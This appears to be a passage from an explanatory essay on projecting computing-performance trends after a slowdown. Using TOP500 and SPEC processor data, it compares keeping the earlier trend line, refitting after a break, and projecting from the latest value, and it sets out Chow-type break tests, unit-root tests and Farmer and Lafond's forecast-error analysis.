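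Growth before a slowdown is by definition faster than growth after it, so an analyst who takes the earlier years as normal may be picking an unusual stretch. The TOP500's earlier line has this weakness. In its 2019 article, The Next Platform described the years before 2013 as a burst in which the total grew somewhat faster than Moore's law, and part of the growth before 2008 came from buyers adding processors to each machine. If the standard were instead the 18-month version of Moore's law, a growth factor of 1.59 a year from June 2008, the entry level in November 2026 would be 46 petaflops. The actual entry-level machine would then be 16 times slower than the standard and six years behind it, instead of 470 times slower and nine and a half years behind.

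Defenders of the earlier line can reasonably reply that it starts in 1993 because the list began then, not because growth was fast. The end date is harder to defend, because analysts chose 2008 after seeing what followed. A reference rate from outside the list, such as Moore's law, avoids this problem but sets a lower standard.

Starting the trend line in 1900 reduces the influence of any one fast period but makes the measurements harder to compare. A census tabulator, a vacuum-tube computer and a graphics processor do different work, so their speeds must be converted to a common unit. In *Trends in the cost of computing*, AI Impacts found that the vertical scale of one standard long series, by the economist William Nordhaus, differs from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude, and suspected a mislabelled axis. Kurzweil gave comparability as his reason for starting the new chart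 in 1939.

Even recent chips are hard to compare. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, the Nvidia RTX 4090 performs about 82 trillion general-purpose operations a second, but its specialised matrix units have a theoretical maximum of 1,321 trillion when they use 8-bit numbers and skip zeros. That is a 16-fold difference, or four doublings, for one chip at one price. The top right point on Jurvetson's 2024 chart is a prediction of what a chip from Mythic, a company he has invested in, could do in 2026 on a newer manufacturing process.

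Jurvetson answers that customers want useful computing, and that 8-bit arithmetic is useful for AI. That is a good reason to count it, but we should then expect the chart to rise when chip makers switch to lower precision, even if performance on older kinds of arithmetic has not improved.

Errors of this kind matter little over a century. A mistake of three orders of magnitude at one end of a 21-order series changes the average growth rate by a seventh, but it is as large as the whole gain from ten years of yearly doubling. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* likewise notes that with that much noise in each point on the long charts, the progress of a few recent years can disappear entirely. A long chart can therefore be too coarse to show a pause, so the lack of a visible slowdown on it is weak evidence that none has happened.

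### A standard that fails as a forecast

The earlier line can be a sensible standard even when it is a bad forecast, and its defenders differ on which way they use it. The Next Platform used it as a standard and did not predict an 8-exaflop machine. Jurvetson uses it as a forecast, calling it the best planning assumption that the trend will last another 20 years. The LessWrong author also uses it as a forecast, giving figures for 2030.

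Forecasts from such lines have a mixed record. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially some years after processor clock speeds stalled in 2004, because manufacturers had put several processors on each chip. That supports Kurzweil's view that one route to faster computing replaces another. But his 2005 book also used an industry road map to project clock speeds to 2016, and actual speeds fell far short. Rik Blok, who tracked the prices of computer parts from 1993, wrote in a 2025 note added to *Trends in Computing* (2011) that his data showed a dramatic slowdown by 2021.

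The best remaining argument for expecting the old pace to return is that growth has moved from the TOP500 list to large companies' AI data centres. The TOP500's editors told ITPro that five American companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the shortage of new machines on the list came from competition for parts, not from slowing technology. If they are right, the list's shortfall exaggerates the slowdown in computing as a whole. That would not return price-performance to Kurzweil's curve, however, because a company can build a larger data centre by spending more on chips that improve at the slower rate.

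## The case for refitting after a break

Analysts who refit a trend line after a slowdown reason that past growth is a guide to future growth only while the process that produced it continues. If that process has changed, a line fitted to the older measurements will be misleading.

The clearest example of refitting comes from the TOP500's editors, who fitted separate lines to the speed of the 500th machine before and after 2008. When Strohmaier presented the June 2019 list, he called the change "a real clean break", with "very stable" growth before and after, according to The Next Platform (2019). Growth stayed slow long after the recession that began in 2007 had ended, which suggests a more lasting change. Some observers had at first blamed the recession, and if the slowdown had been only a temporary dip, the earlier line might have been a fair guide to the recovery.

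### Testing for a break

A bend that looks obvious on a chart can still be due to chance. The usual check is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst picks a candidate date, fits one line to all the data, fits separate lines to the data before and after that date, and compares the scatter around the single line with the scatter around the pair.

Processor speeds are a good example. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy, 2012), the opening chapter of a standard textbook by Hennessy and David Patterson, charts the scores of leading processors on SPEC, an industry set of benchmark programs. The scores are multiples of the speed of a 1978 minicomputer, the VAX-11/780. The yearly scores rise from 5 in 1986 to 6,043 in 2003 and 24,129 in 2010. The chapter puts a break at 2003, with growth of about 52 percent a year before it and at most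 22 percent a year after.

A single least-squares line through the logarithms of all 25 scores has a growth factor of 1.44. Its squared residuals add up to 2.894, so it typically misses a score by a factor of 1.4. Separate lines for 1986 to 2003 and 2004 to 2010 have growth factors of 1.52 and 1.27. Their combined squared residuals add up to 0.371, and the typical miss falls to a factor of 1.13.

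Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have four adjustable numbers instead of two. The test therefore asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With S₁ for the squared residuals from one line, S₂ for those from two lines and n for the number of data points, the statistic is

W = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

Here W is (2.894 − 0.371) / (0.371 / 21), or about 143. Textbooks often use W/2 instead and call it F. If growth had never changed and the errors were independent, W would exceed 6 only about 5% of the time. By this test, a single line fits the data very poorly.

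### Searching for the date

The figure of 6 applies only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Few analysts do this. They usually notice a bend first and then test for a break there, which biases the test toward finding one.

The honest way to choose a break date is to test every plausible date and report the best one. The table shows six of the dates tested for the processor scores, including the best.

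| Last year of the first line | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | S₂ | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.56 | 1.31 | 0.395 | 133 |
| 2000 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 0.324 | 167 |
| 2001 | 1.53 | 1.26 | 0.322 | 167 |
| 2002 | 1.53 | 1.25 | 0.348 | 153 |
| 2003 | 1.52 | 1.27 | 0.371 | 143 |
| 2004 | 1.51 | 1.27 | 0.559 | 88 |

The best split comes after 2001, and a split after 2000 is almost as good, so the search puts the break two or three years earlier than the textbook does.

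Searching for a break date requires a stricter threshold than testing a fixed date because the search picks the date where the break looks strongest, which may be due to chance. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) showed that the usual theory fails here because the break date has no meaning if there was no break. Andrews (2003) published a corrected table under the same title. Its 5 percent threshold is 5.97 for a date fixed at the middle of the data and 11.72 for a search that leaves out the first and last 15 percent. The test statistic for the processor scores is well above 11.72. The table assumes explanatory variables whose distribution is stable over time. Calendar years only increase, which violates this assumption, so a result near the threshold would need a table made for trends.

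The test can also overstate the evidence for a break in small samples. The econometrician Bruce Hansen, in his lecture *Structural Breaks* (2012), applied the search to a forecasting model of US economic growth with quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. He got a W of 27, which is significant at the 1 percent level by the standard table. But when he simulated the test on artificial data with no break, W was that large about 10 percent of the time.

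Leaving out the last 15 percent of the data also means the search detects breaks late. It could not have considered a break at the 31st TOP500 list, in June 2008, until the 37th list came out in June 2011. Hansen notes that these tests have little power near the end of the data, which is the part that matters most to a forecaster.

When a series may have several breaks, the number of possible combinations of dates grows very quickly. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, give an algorithm that avoids checking every combination. It calculates the scatter for each possible segment once, then finds the sequence of segments with the least total scatter. For the 68 TOP500 lists, there are at most 2,346 segments to calculate. An analyst fitting a trend line has to estimate all the dates together. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and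 Perron, 2018) explains that finding the largest break, splitting the data there and searching each part again gives the right dates in many kinds of regression, but not in linear trends.

### Lists that share their machines

The calculation above assumes that each year's error is independent of the others. That assumption is misleading for TOP500 data, because successive editions share most of their machines. Strohmaier and colleagues report that, until 2012, an average of about 190 of the 500 machines were new on each list, so about 310 carried over from the previous one. In *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, Khan, Sim and colleagues (2021) counted 10,709 machines on the first 54 lists. Those lists have 27,000 places, so the average machine appeared on about two and a half lists.

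Suppose several large orders happen to arrive together and one list is unusually strong. Most of its machines are still on the list six months later, so the next list will look strong as well. The two lists are not independent evidence that growth was fast.

The size of the problem is easy to estimate roughly. If each error carries over a fraction ρ of the error before it, the standard error of a fitted growth rate is larger than the ordinary formula gives by a factor of about

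√((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

Setting ρ equal to the 62 percent overlap gives a factor of 2.1, so an ordinary confidence interval would be about half as wide as it should be. W is too large for the same reason, by about the square of the factor. The 31 lists from June 1993 to June 2008 would hold about as much information as seven independent ones. In November 2026, when 473 machines carried over, the factor would be 6. These figures are rough because machines drop off the bottom of the list instead of leaving at random.

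One remedy is to use only the machines that are new to each list. Strohmaier and colleagues did this when they studied processors, but they fitted their trend lines to the 500th machine, whatever its age. Another remedy is to use a standard error formula that allows for correlation, though Casini and Perron warn that tests can still go wrong when the correlation is strong.

The processor scores have a milder form of the same fault. Even with the best split, the scores lie above the fitted line in every year from 1991 to 1998, which would rarely happen if the errors were independent. The most cautious assumption is that shocks never fade, as in the model that Farmer and Lafond prefer. Under that assumption, the test should use yearly growth rates instead of levels. Searching the 24 yearly growth rates for a change in their average puts the break after 2003, the textbook's date, with average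 growth of 52 percent a year before it and 22 percent after. W falls to 12.7, just above this simpler test's 1 percent threshold of 12.16 and well above its 5 percent threshold of 8.68. The evidence for a break is still good, but much weaker than it appeared when W was 167.

### One average or a smooth curve

Some analysts would rather not pick a break date, and the simplest way to avoid it is to fit one trend to the whole series. In *Green HPC*, a study of supercomputers' energy use, Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) report that Linpack performance on the TOP500 has doubled every 1.87 years on average, slightly faster than the two-year version of Moore's law. They also describe "a clear breaking point" in the second half of 2013, so their average covers two periods that they regard as different.

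In their own data, the performance of the list as a whole rose 7.07-fold from late 2010 to late 2014 (doubling every 1.4 years), 4.58-fold over the next four years (every 1.8 years) and 3.44-fold over the four years after that (every 2.2 years). The average doubling time of 1.87 years fits the middle period well but is too slow for the first and too fast for the last. It also cannot be the average for the list's whole history, because the combined performance of the 500 machines doubled every 1.25 years between June 1993 and June 2018.

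The alternative is a curve whose growth rate declines smoothly. Zhang (2022) proposes one in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, on the ground that each improvement is harder to get than the last. Where Moore's law makes the logarithm of performance a straight line in time, Zhang makes it

y = a × t / ln t + b

with t counted in years from 1943 and a and b fitted to the data. The curve keeps rising but bends gently downwards. Zhang fits it to transistor density and energy efficiency, and reports that it also follows the TOP500's total better than Moore's law does.

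The curve bends very little, though. If Zhang kept the 1943 starting year for supercomputers, the slope of t / ln t, which is (ln t − 1) / (ln t)², falls by only 8 percent between 1993 and 2026. The total's growth factor fell from 1.85 before 2008 to 1.39 after 2018, a drop of nearly half on a logarithmic scale. His curve would then be almost straight over the life of the list and would miss most of the slowdown. He compares it with Moore's law but not with two straight segments, which would be a harder test.

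These 25 processor scores give little reason to prefer a sudden break to a steady slowdown. The Chow test cannot rule out a steady slowdown, because two lines also fit a smooth bend much better than one line does. A parabola fitted to the logarithms of the scores leaves squared residuals of 0.353, against 0.322 for two lines split after 2001. The two lines fit slightly better, but they have four adjustable numbers and a break date chosen by search, while the parabola has only three adjustable numbers.

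The line fitted to the scores for 2002 to 2010 projects a 6.2-fold gain from 2010 to 2018, and the parabola projects a 3.2-fold gain. Growth rates in a conference presentation by Thompson (2020) imply that the actual gain was about 2.2-fold, so the parabola was closer. But a parabola eventually reverses direction, and this one projects processors getting slower from 2025. Although the refitted line is less accurate here, it gives less absurd results if extended too far.

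### Refitting more than once

Single-processor speed is a good test of refitting because analysts have refitted its trend line repeatedly. The table combines the 2012 textbook chapter's rates for the years to 2003 with Thompson's rates for the years since.

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1986 | about 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
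| 2011 to 2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015 to 2018 | 4% | 18 years |

The next edition of the chapter, by Hennessy and Patterson, says that performance now doubles every 20 years.

By 2018, the 52 percent line was almost 60 times the speeds these rates imply. The 23 percent line, extended from 2011, would have been 2.4 times too high. Refitting clearly gave better forecasts, but the new lines did not last long. The fast period ran for 17 years, and the periods after it ran for eight, four and three. A ten-year projection of the latest rate assumes that it will last longer than any of the three periods since 2003.

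Some of these breaks may not be real. Between 1986 and 2010, the logarithm of yearly growth typically differed from its average by about 0.14, even after allowing for the 2003 break. With this much variation, the difference between growth of 12 percent a year in the four years before 2015 and 4 percent a year in the three years after is smaller than its standard error. The evidence for a slowdown in 2003 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a separate one in 2015.

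Later data also suggest that the rate of 4 percent was too pessimistic, at least for ordinary computers. *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, puts SPEC results from different versions of the benchmark on one scale, using machines that had run more than one version. Its annual growth rates are 26.2 percent for the 1992 version, 25.9 for the 1995 version, 14.2 for the 2000 version, 13.9 for the 2007 version and 10.5 for the 2017 version. The average desktop computer became ten times faster in the first decade and took another two decades to become ten times faster again. These rates are averages for the computers on sale, not the fastest chips, so they should not match the textbook's rates exactly. At 10.5 percent a year, performance doubles every seven years rather than every 20.

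### Noise, chosen dates and the next break

Critics of refitting have a good point that noise can distort a trend fitted to only a few scores. The scores for 2003, 2004 and 2005 were 6,043, 6,681 and 7,108, and an analyst who refitted in 2005 would have found growth of about 8 percent a year. But the top score in 2006 was 67 percent higher than in 2005, and growth from 2003 to 2010 averaged 22 percent a year. Even with all nine scores from 2002 to 2010, the ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for growth runs from 21 to 30 percent a year, or a 7-fold to 14-fold gain over ten years, and correlated errors would widen it.

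Estimates for the same years also disagreed. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) quotes an estimate of about 5 percent growth a year from Bill Dally of Nvidia, and describes a graph by Chuck Moore of AMD on which speed had recently started to fall. The textbook published that year gave a figure of up to 22 percent, but noted that single-processor speed had become hard to measure because the best scores since 2007 came from programs that automatically spread work over several processors.

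Defenders of refitting can limit the noise by using more data. Hansen cites a result by Pesaran and Timmermann that the best estimation window includes every observation after the break and some from before it. The older data bias the estimate a little but make it much less erratic. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, this method gained little over splitting the data at the estimated break. Hansen recommends the split, though he also says there is no good theory of how to forecast after breaks. The practical advice is to wait for a reasonable number of observations before trusting a new line, which rules out most refits to only three or four years of data.

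The objection that an analyst can pick the date to get a convenient result is easier to answer. The search replaces the analyst's choice with a rule, and the higher threshold accounts for the search. Showing results for several dates also helps. In the processor data, any split from 2000 to 2004 gives later growth of 25 to 27 percent a year, so the choice among those dates hardly matters. Shape of Code's periods begin when SPEC revised its benchmark, so nobody chose them to produce a slowdown. The blog places the change around 2007, but in its own figures the large drop in growth came with the 2000 version, and growth was almost the same before and after 2007.

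Weak breaks are harder to date. For the break in US economic growth, Hansen got a 90 percent interval of 1979 to 1982 from one standard method and 1981 to 2011 from another. A refitted line that starts at a date this uncertain is nearly arbitrary, so it would be better to report a range of lines.

Critics of refitting complain that each refit needs another, and the processor data bear this out. That is a reason not to trust any line for long, but it is no reason to prefer the earlier line. A forecaster can widen the forecast range to cover another break in either direction. The growth rate of processors rose in 1986 before it fell in 2003, and a forecaster who expected only slowdowns would have missed the fastest period on record.

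Refitting also doesn't require discarding the earlier line. The 2012 chapter gives the slower rate for the years since 2003 and, in the same sentence, puts processors at about a fifth of the speed they would have reached with 52 percent growth. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) likewise reports that by 2018 chips were about a factor of 15 below Moore's prediction. According to IEEE Spectrum's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018), Patterson described this gap to engineers as being behind "where we should be".

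## The case for projecting from the latest value

A forecaster can also ignore the old trend line and start from the latest measurement, adding the average growth of past years and widening the forecast range the further ahead it reaches. For the 500th machine on the TOP500, a forecast made in November 2026 would start at 2.857 petaflops, however far that is below the pre-2008 trend. People who use this rule accept that performance has fallen below the old trend but doubt that it will catch up.

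### Shortfalls that fade and shortfalls that stay

The argument turns on which of two models describes the data. In the first, the logarithm of performance, y, scatters around a fixed line:

y = a + b × t + noise

Statisticians call this a trend-stationary model. A bad year puts one point below the line and has no effect on where the line goes next. The alternative is the random walk with drift, in which each value starts from the one before:

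yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly growth on the logarithmic scale, and nₜ is the shock in year t. Applying the equation year after year from a starting value y₀ gives

yₜ = y₀ + μ × t + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ)

In the integrated model, each value includes the sum of all past shocks, so a bad year lowers all later values by the same ratio. Without shocks, this model and the trend-stationary model give the same straight line. *Integration Versus Trend Stationarity in Time Series* (1992) therefore places the essential difference between them in the process that drives the random part.

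An invented example shows how far apart the forecasts can be. Suppose performance grows by a factor of 1.5 a year for 20 years and reaches 100, then grows by a factor of only 1.2 a year for five years. It is now 249, about a third of the 759 it would have reached on the old trend. The table gives five forecasts made at that point.

| Forecast | Next year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
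| Trend line, whole gap closes at once | 1,140 | 5,770 | 43,800 |
| Trend line, a fifth of the remaining gap closes each year | 470 | 4,000 | 38,800 |
| Random walk, old growth factor of 1.5 | 370 | 1,890 | 14,300 |
| Random walk, average growth of all 25 years (1.43) | 360 | 1,510 | 9,200 |
| Random walk, average growth of the five bad years (1.2) | 300 | 620 | 1,540 |

The simplest trend-line forecast is hard to believe because it requires performance to rise 4.6-fold in a single year. The second row shows a fairer version, in which the shortfall (on the logarithmic scale) shrinks gradually and is nearly gone after ten years. In the third row, growth also returns to normal, but the shortfall stays at a factor of three permanently.

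The last two rows differ from the third only in which years the forecaster averages. The bottom row matches the refitted line because the bad years in this example are perfectly regular. Projecting from the latest value can therefore give the same line as refitting. It fixes the starting point, but the forecaster still has to decide how much history to average.

Both kinds of shortfall occur in practice. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, studied what countries pay for solar and wind power. They found that a country with unusually high solar installation costs closes about 15 percent of the gap each year, and suggest that this is because countries learn from one another. But they forecast the worldwide cost of solar panels with the error formula for a random walk. This difference makes sense because a lagging country can copy others, while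 the best producers in the world have nobody ahead of them to copy. By the same reasoning, a chip maker that falls behind its rivals is more likely to return to trend than an industry that has slowed as a whole.

### Why the forecast range widens

In the trend-stationary model with independent noise, a forecaster who knew a and b exactly would be as uncertain about next year's value as about the value 20 years from now. In the random walk, uncertainty grows the further ahead one forecasts, and Farmer and Lafond calculate how fast.

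The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel in that average, which leaves

μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ) / m

so only the first and last values of the window count. The forecast for τ years ahead is yₜ + μ̂ × τ. Subtracting it from the true value leaves an error with two parts:

error = τ × (μ − μ̂) + (sum of the next τ shocks)

Let K be the standard deviation of a single year's shock. The future shocks are independent, so their sum has variance K²τ. The estimated drift has variance K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m. The past shocks behind the drift estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

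expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term remains even with a perfect estimate of the drift. The second term is larger than the first when the forecast covers more years than the growth data. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30 with five years of data and 10 + 5 = 15 with 20 years.

Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.24 for the price of a transistor. With that value, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 3.7 if it uses five years of data and 2.5 if it uses 20 years. A 20-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 11 with five years of data and 4.6 with 20 years.

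In practice, K must also be estimated. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). For m = 5, this doubles the error.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond then checked whether real forecasts miss by as much as the formula predicts. They began with yearly cost data for 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. The remaining 53 include transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer.

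For each technology they took six consecutive years of data, averaged the five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the series. They repeated this, moving the window forward one year at a time, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Because transistor prices are far more erratic than milk prices, they divided each error by the estimated K for that technology so that they could pool all the errors.

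The pooled squared errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, so they let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon and the shape of their full distribution.

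The value of θ is the least secure part of the result. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. Averaging their estimates from the individual series gave about 0.25, which their tests rejected. They concede that their series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified.

Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies for their test by how much each improved over the whole period, including the years the forecasts were meant to predict. A technology that improved quickly and then stalled for good would have been less likely to be included, so the sample may understate the risk of a lasting slowdown. Only four of the 53 technologies are hardware, while 39 are in the chemical group, and many of the chemical series end in 1972.

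Even in this sample, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond caution that few technologies have series long enough to test forecasts that far ahead. They also say that some series contain clear breaks, but that the measured errors already include the effects of these breaks. In their view, breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

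### Moore's law and Wright's law

An earlier back-test on much the same data used trend lines instead. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted each formula by least squares to the data before a chosen date and scored its forecasts for later years.

One formula was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. Under this law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between formulas.

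The two laws gave such similar results because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, then costs fall 20 percent every three years, which is Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found this pattern in almost every series. They also dropped a formula that combined the two laws because it forecast badly, even though it fitted past data well.

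When production growth slows, Wright's law predicts slower progress per year, while Moore's law predicts no change in the rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that, if deployment slows as they think it must, the median cost of solar electricity in 2050 will be $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's. They describe the best method as an open question. Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, but back-tests usually treat future production as known. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) did this when they tested it on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, and it still did only about as well as Moore's law.

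Nagy and colleagues considered starting each forecast from the latest value but decided against it, partly because the errors were more stable when forecasts started from the trend line. Their solar forecast shows the drawback of this choice. Solar prices had risen in the years before 2009, where their data ended, so the forecast for the following year dropped sharply below the last observed price. They reported that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived, and solar costs did resume their fall. But Farmer and Lafond report that, on average across technologies, the trend-line method was less accurate at short range than a random walk.

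Lafond and colleagues give a statistical reason for preferring yearly changes to levels. If two quantities each drift steadily in one direction, a regression of one on the other can fit very well even when they are unrelated. Fitting levels produced a standard warning sign of this problem in about half of the researchers' series.

### Newer back-tests

Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the random-walk method has been tested on more than 50 series, and that later renewable costs have typically been within its 95 percent intervals. Their study also shows a weakness of projecting average growth. The cost of wind turbines has fallen about 4 percent a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Turbines therefore make up a shrinking share of the total cost, so the overall decline must slow. They expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour,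 which an average of past growth would miss.

Other recent tests mostly favour simple methods. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) found that S-curves forecast about as well as a simple ARIMA model, from the family that includes the random walk. It recommended ARIMA over the S-curve, although the paper's own neural network did better on emerging technologies.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) instead predicts whether the best available product will improve on a given capability in a given year. In the 19 test years from 2005 to 2023, a model using only four facts about the history of the frontier usually ranked the capabilities better than one that added twenty indicators about the products on sale. The larger model was also overconfident when it gave an advance a high probability.

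Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives evidence for refitting instead. It fits eight curves to early data on four measures of AI ability and scores each on how well it forecasts later data. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from separate lines for ordinary language models and for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the other.

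This is decent evidence that a forecaster should abandon a single trend after a large change, though the main test covered only six months ahead. All eight curves in that test were trend curves, so it did not include a forecast that starts from the latest value.

### Why statistical tests rarely settle the question

A direct test of the two models would estimate ρ, the fraction of a shortfall that remains from one year to the next. If ρ is below 1, the shortfall fades. If ρ is exactly 1, which statisticians call a unit root, the series is a random walk.

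Economists have argued about unit roots for more than 40 years. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, applied tests that Dickey and Fuller had developed. Simkins's *Business cycles, trends, and random walks in macroeconomic time series* reports that the results favoured a random walk over a simple trend for a wide variety of series. But these tests assume a random walk and reject it only on strong evidence, so failing to reject it is weak support for it.

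According to the standard Dickey–Fuller table, a test on 25 yearly values of a series with a trend rejects a random walk at the 5 percent level only if the estimate of ρ is below about 0.28. With 50 values, the threshold is about 0.60. If the true ρ were 0.8, half of any shortfall would disappear in about three years. For a planner, this would be very different from a random walk, but the test would usually fail to distinguish the two with 25 years of data.

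*High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (2019) notes that unit-root tests which allow for a trend are considerably less powerful than those which do not. The less powerful tests are still needed for computing performance, which always has a trend, because a test that leaves the trend out gives false alarms at the wrong rate.

Breaks cause a different problem. Suppose a series closely follows one line, bends once, and then closely follows another. In a test that allows for only one line, the bend looks like a shock that never faded, because the series never returns to the old line. Perron (1989) showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that standard tests cannot reject a random walk in this situation, even with unlimited data. When he allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash and a change in slope after 1973,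 he rejected the random walk for most of the economic series he examined.

Perron's alternative is close to how the TOP500's editors describe the performance of their 500th-ranked machine, with one slope before 2008 and another after. An analyst could therefore conclude that this series is a random walk when it is really a trend with a break. The reverse mistake is just as easy, because a random walk wanders, and an analyst who looks for a bend in one will usually find it. Another objection to Perron's result is that he knew about the crash and the oil shock before he chose his break dates.

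More data on the same series may not help much. *Unit Roots in Macroeconomic Time Series* argues that the useful question about American output is how much of its movement is permanent and how much is temporary, and that existing data cannot answer it accurately. The choice still matters because the two models describe many economic series very differently, as Rudebusch (1992) found in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*.

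Farmer and Lafond judged the random walk by its forecasts because most of their series, often only 15 or 20 years long, were too short for unit-root tests. This was a sensible compromise, but a method that forecasts best on average over 53 technologies may still be wrong for any one of them.

### How much history to average

Farmer and Lafond also found that errors fell steadily as they lengthened the window from m = 4 to m = 16, about as the formula predicts for a process with constant average growth. They concluded that a forecaster should use all the data available. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test windows longer than m = 16.

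A break changes the calculation. The forecaster should then keep only some of the older data, as Pesaran and Timmermann showed, and for a random walk the right amount has a simple formula. Suppose the average growth rate changed by δ on the logarithmic scale, n years ago, and the forecaster uses N years in total. The older years bias the estimated drift by δ × (N − n)/N, while the variance of the estimate is K²/N. The expected squared error in the drift is therefore

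δ² × ((N − n)/N)² + K²/N

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best share of the window to take from before the break:

(N − n)/N = K² / (2nδ²)

If the right-hand side comes to 1 or more, the break is too small to matter and the forecaster should keep everything.

By mid-2015, seven years after the break in the TOP500's entry level, the growth factor had fallen from 1.91 to 1.55, so δ was 0.21. The list's own K is uncertain, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their curve for that relationship gives a K of about 0.34 for a series growing this fast. With that K, the best share is 19 percent, or less than two years of data from before 2008.

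Compared with a clean split at 2008, those extra years would reduce the squared error in the drift by only a tenth, and a gain this small is consistent with Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations. Keeping all 22 years would increase the squared error by half. If growth had changed by only 0.10, however, the best window would have been longer than the whole list.

Farmer and Lafond's advice to use all the data suits a typical technology but not the TOP500, where the break in the trend was large compared with the noise. A forecaster could have known this in mid-2015, because the list's editors had reported a year earlier that the entry level's growth had dropped from 90 to 55 percent a year after 2008.

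### Three rules on the 500th machine

The 500th machine is a convenient test because all three rules were available in mid-2015, when it ran at 165 teraflops. The result for November 2026, 11 years and five months later, is now known. The table gives each rule's forecasts in petaflops and includes a second version of the latest-value rule that averages growth only since June 2008.

| Rule | Growth factor | June 2018 | Nov. 2020 | Nov. 2026 | Final miss |
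|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier line, from June 1993 | 1.91 | 4.5 | 21 | 1,040 | 364 times too high |
| Latest value, average growth since 1993 | 1.80 | 0.96 | 3.9 | 132 | 46 times too high |
| 2015 refit, from the latest value | 1.55 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 24.6 | 8.6 times too high |
| Latest value, average growth since 2008 | 1.52 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 6.6 times too high |
| Actual | – | 0.716 | 1.32 | 2.857 | – |

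The entry level rose from 422 megaflops on the first list in 1993 to 165 teraflops in 2015, an average growth factor of 1.80 a year over 22 years. Compounding that growth for 11.4 years from 165 teraflops gives 132 petaflops. The refit in the third row starts from the actual machine of 2015. Extending the same line from June 2008 instead gives values 17 percent higher.

Starting from the latest value helped, but the growth rate mattered more. The earlier line was already 3.9 times too high in mid-2015. Starting it at 165 teraflops with the same growth factor of 1.91 would have cut the forecast from 1,040 petaflops to 267. Lowering the factor to 1.80 halves that forecast, and lowering it further to 1.55 divides the result by more than five. The last two rules in the table differ little because both use growth since 2008.

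The remaining error comes from a later slowdown that none of the rules allowed for, not from the choice made in 2015. The refit was 14 percent too low in June 2018 and a third too high in November 2020, and it went badly wrong only after that, when growth slowed again. A forecast of no growth would have been too low by a factor of 17, but still closer than either the earlier line or the latest-value rule with growth since 1993.

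The shortest window is not necessarily best. The entry level grew by a factor of 1.23 in the year to mid-2015, and extending that rate gives 1.8 petaflops for November 2026, closer than anything in the table. The one-year rule did well in 2015 because growth happened to be slow that year and stayed slow for the next decade. But extending the growth of the six months to June 2008 would have given a forecast for June 2018 that was almost 60 times too high.

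Which rule forecasts better also depends on the starting date. In June 2008 the latest value was unusually high, so projecting from it with average growth since 1993 gave 943 teraflops for mid-2015. The earlier line gave 643, also far too high but closer to the actual 165. A later start doesn't guarantee a better forecast. From June 2018, an annual growth factor of 1.55 gives 29 petaflops for November 2026, ten times the actual figure, although this forecast covers three fewer years than one starting in 2015.

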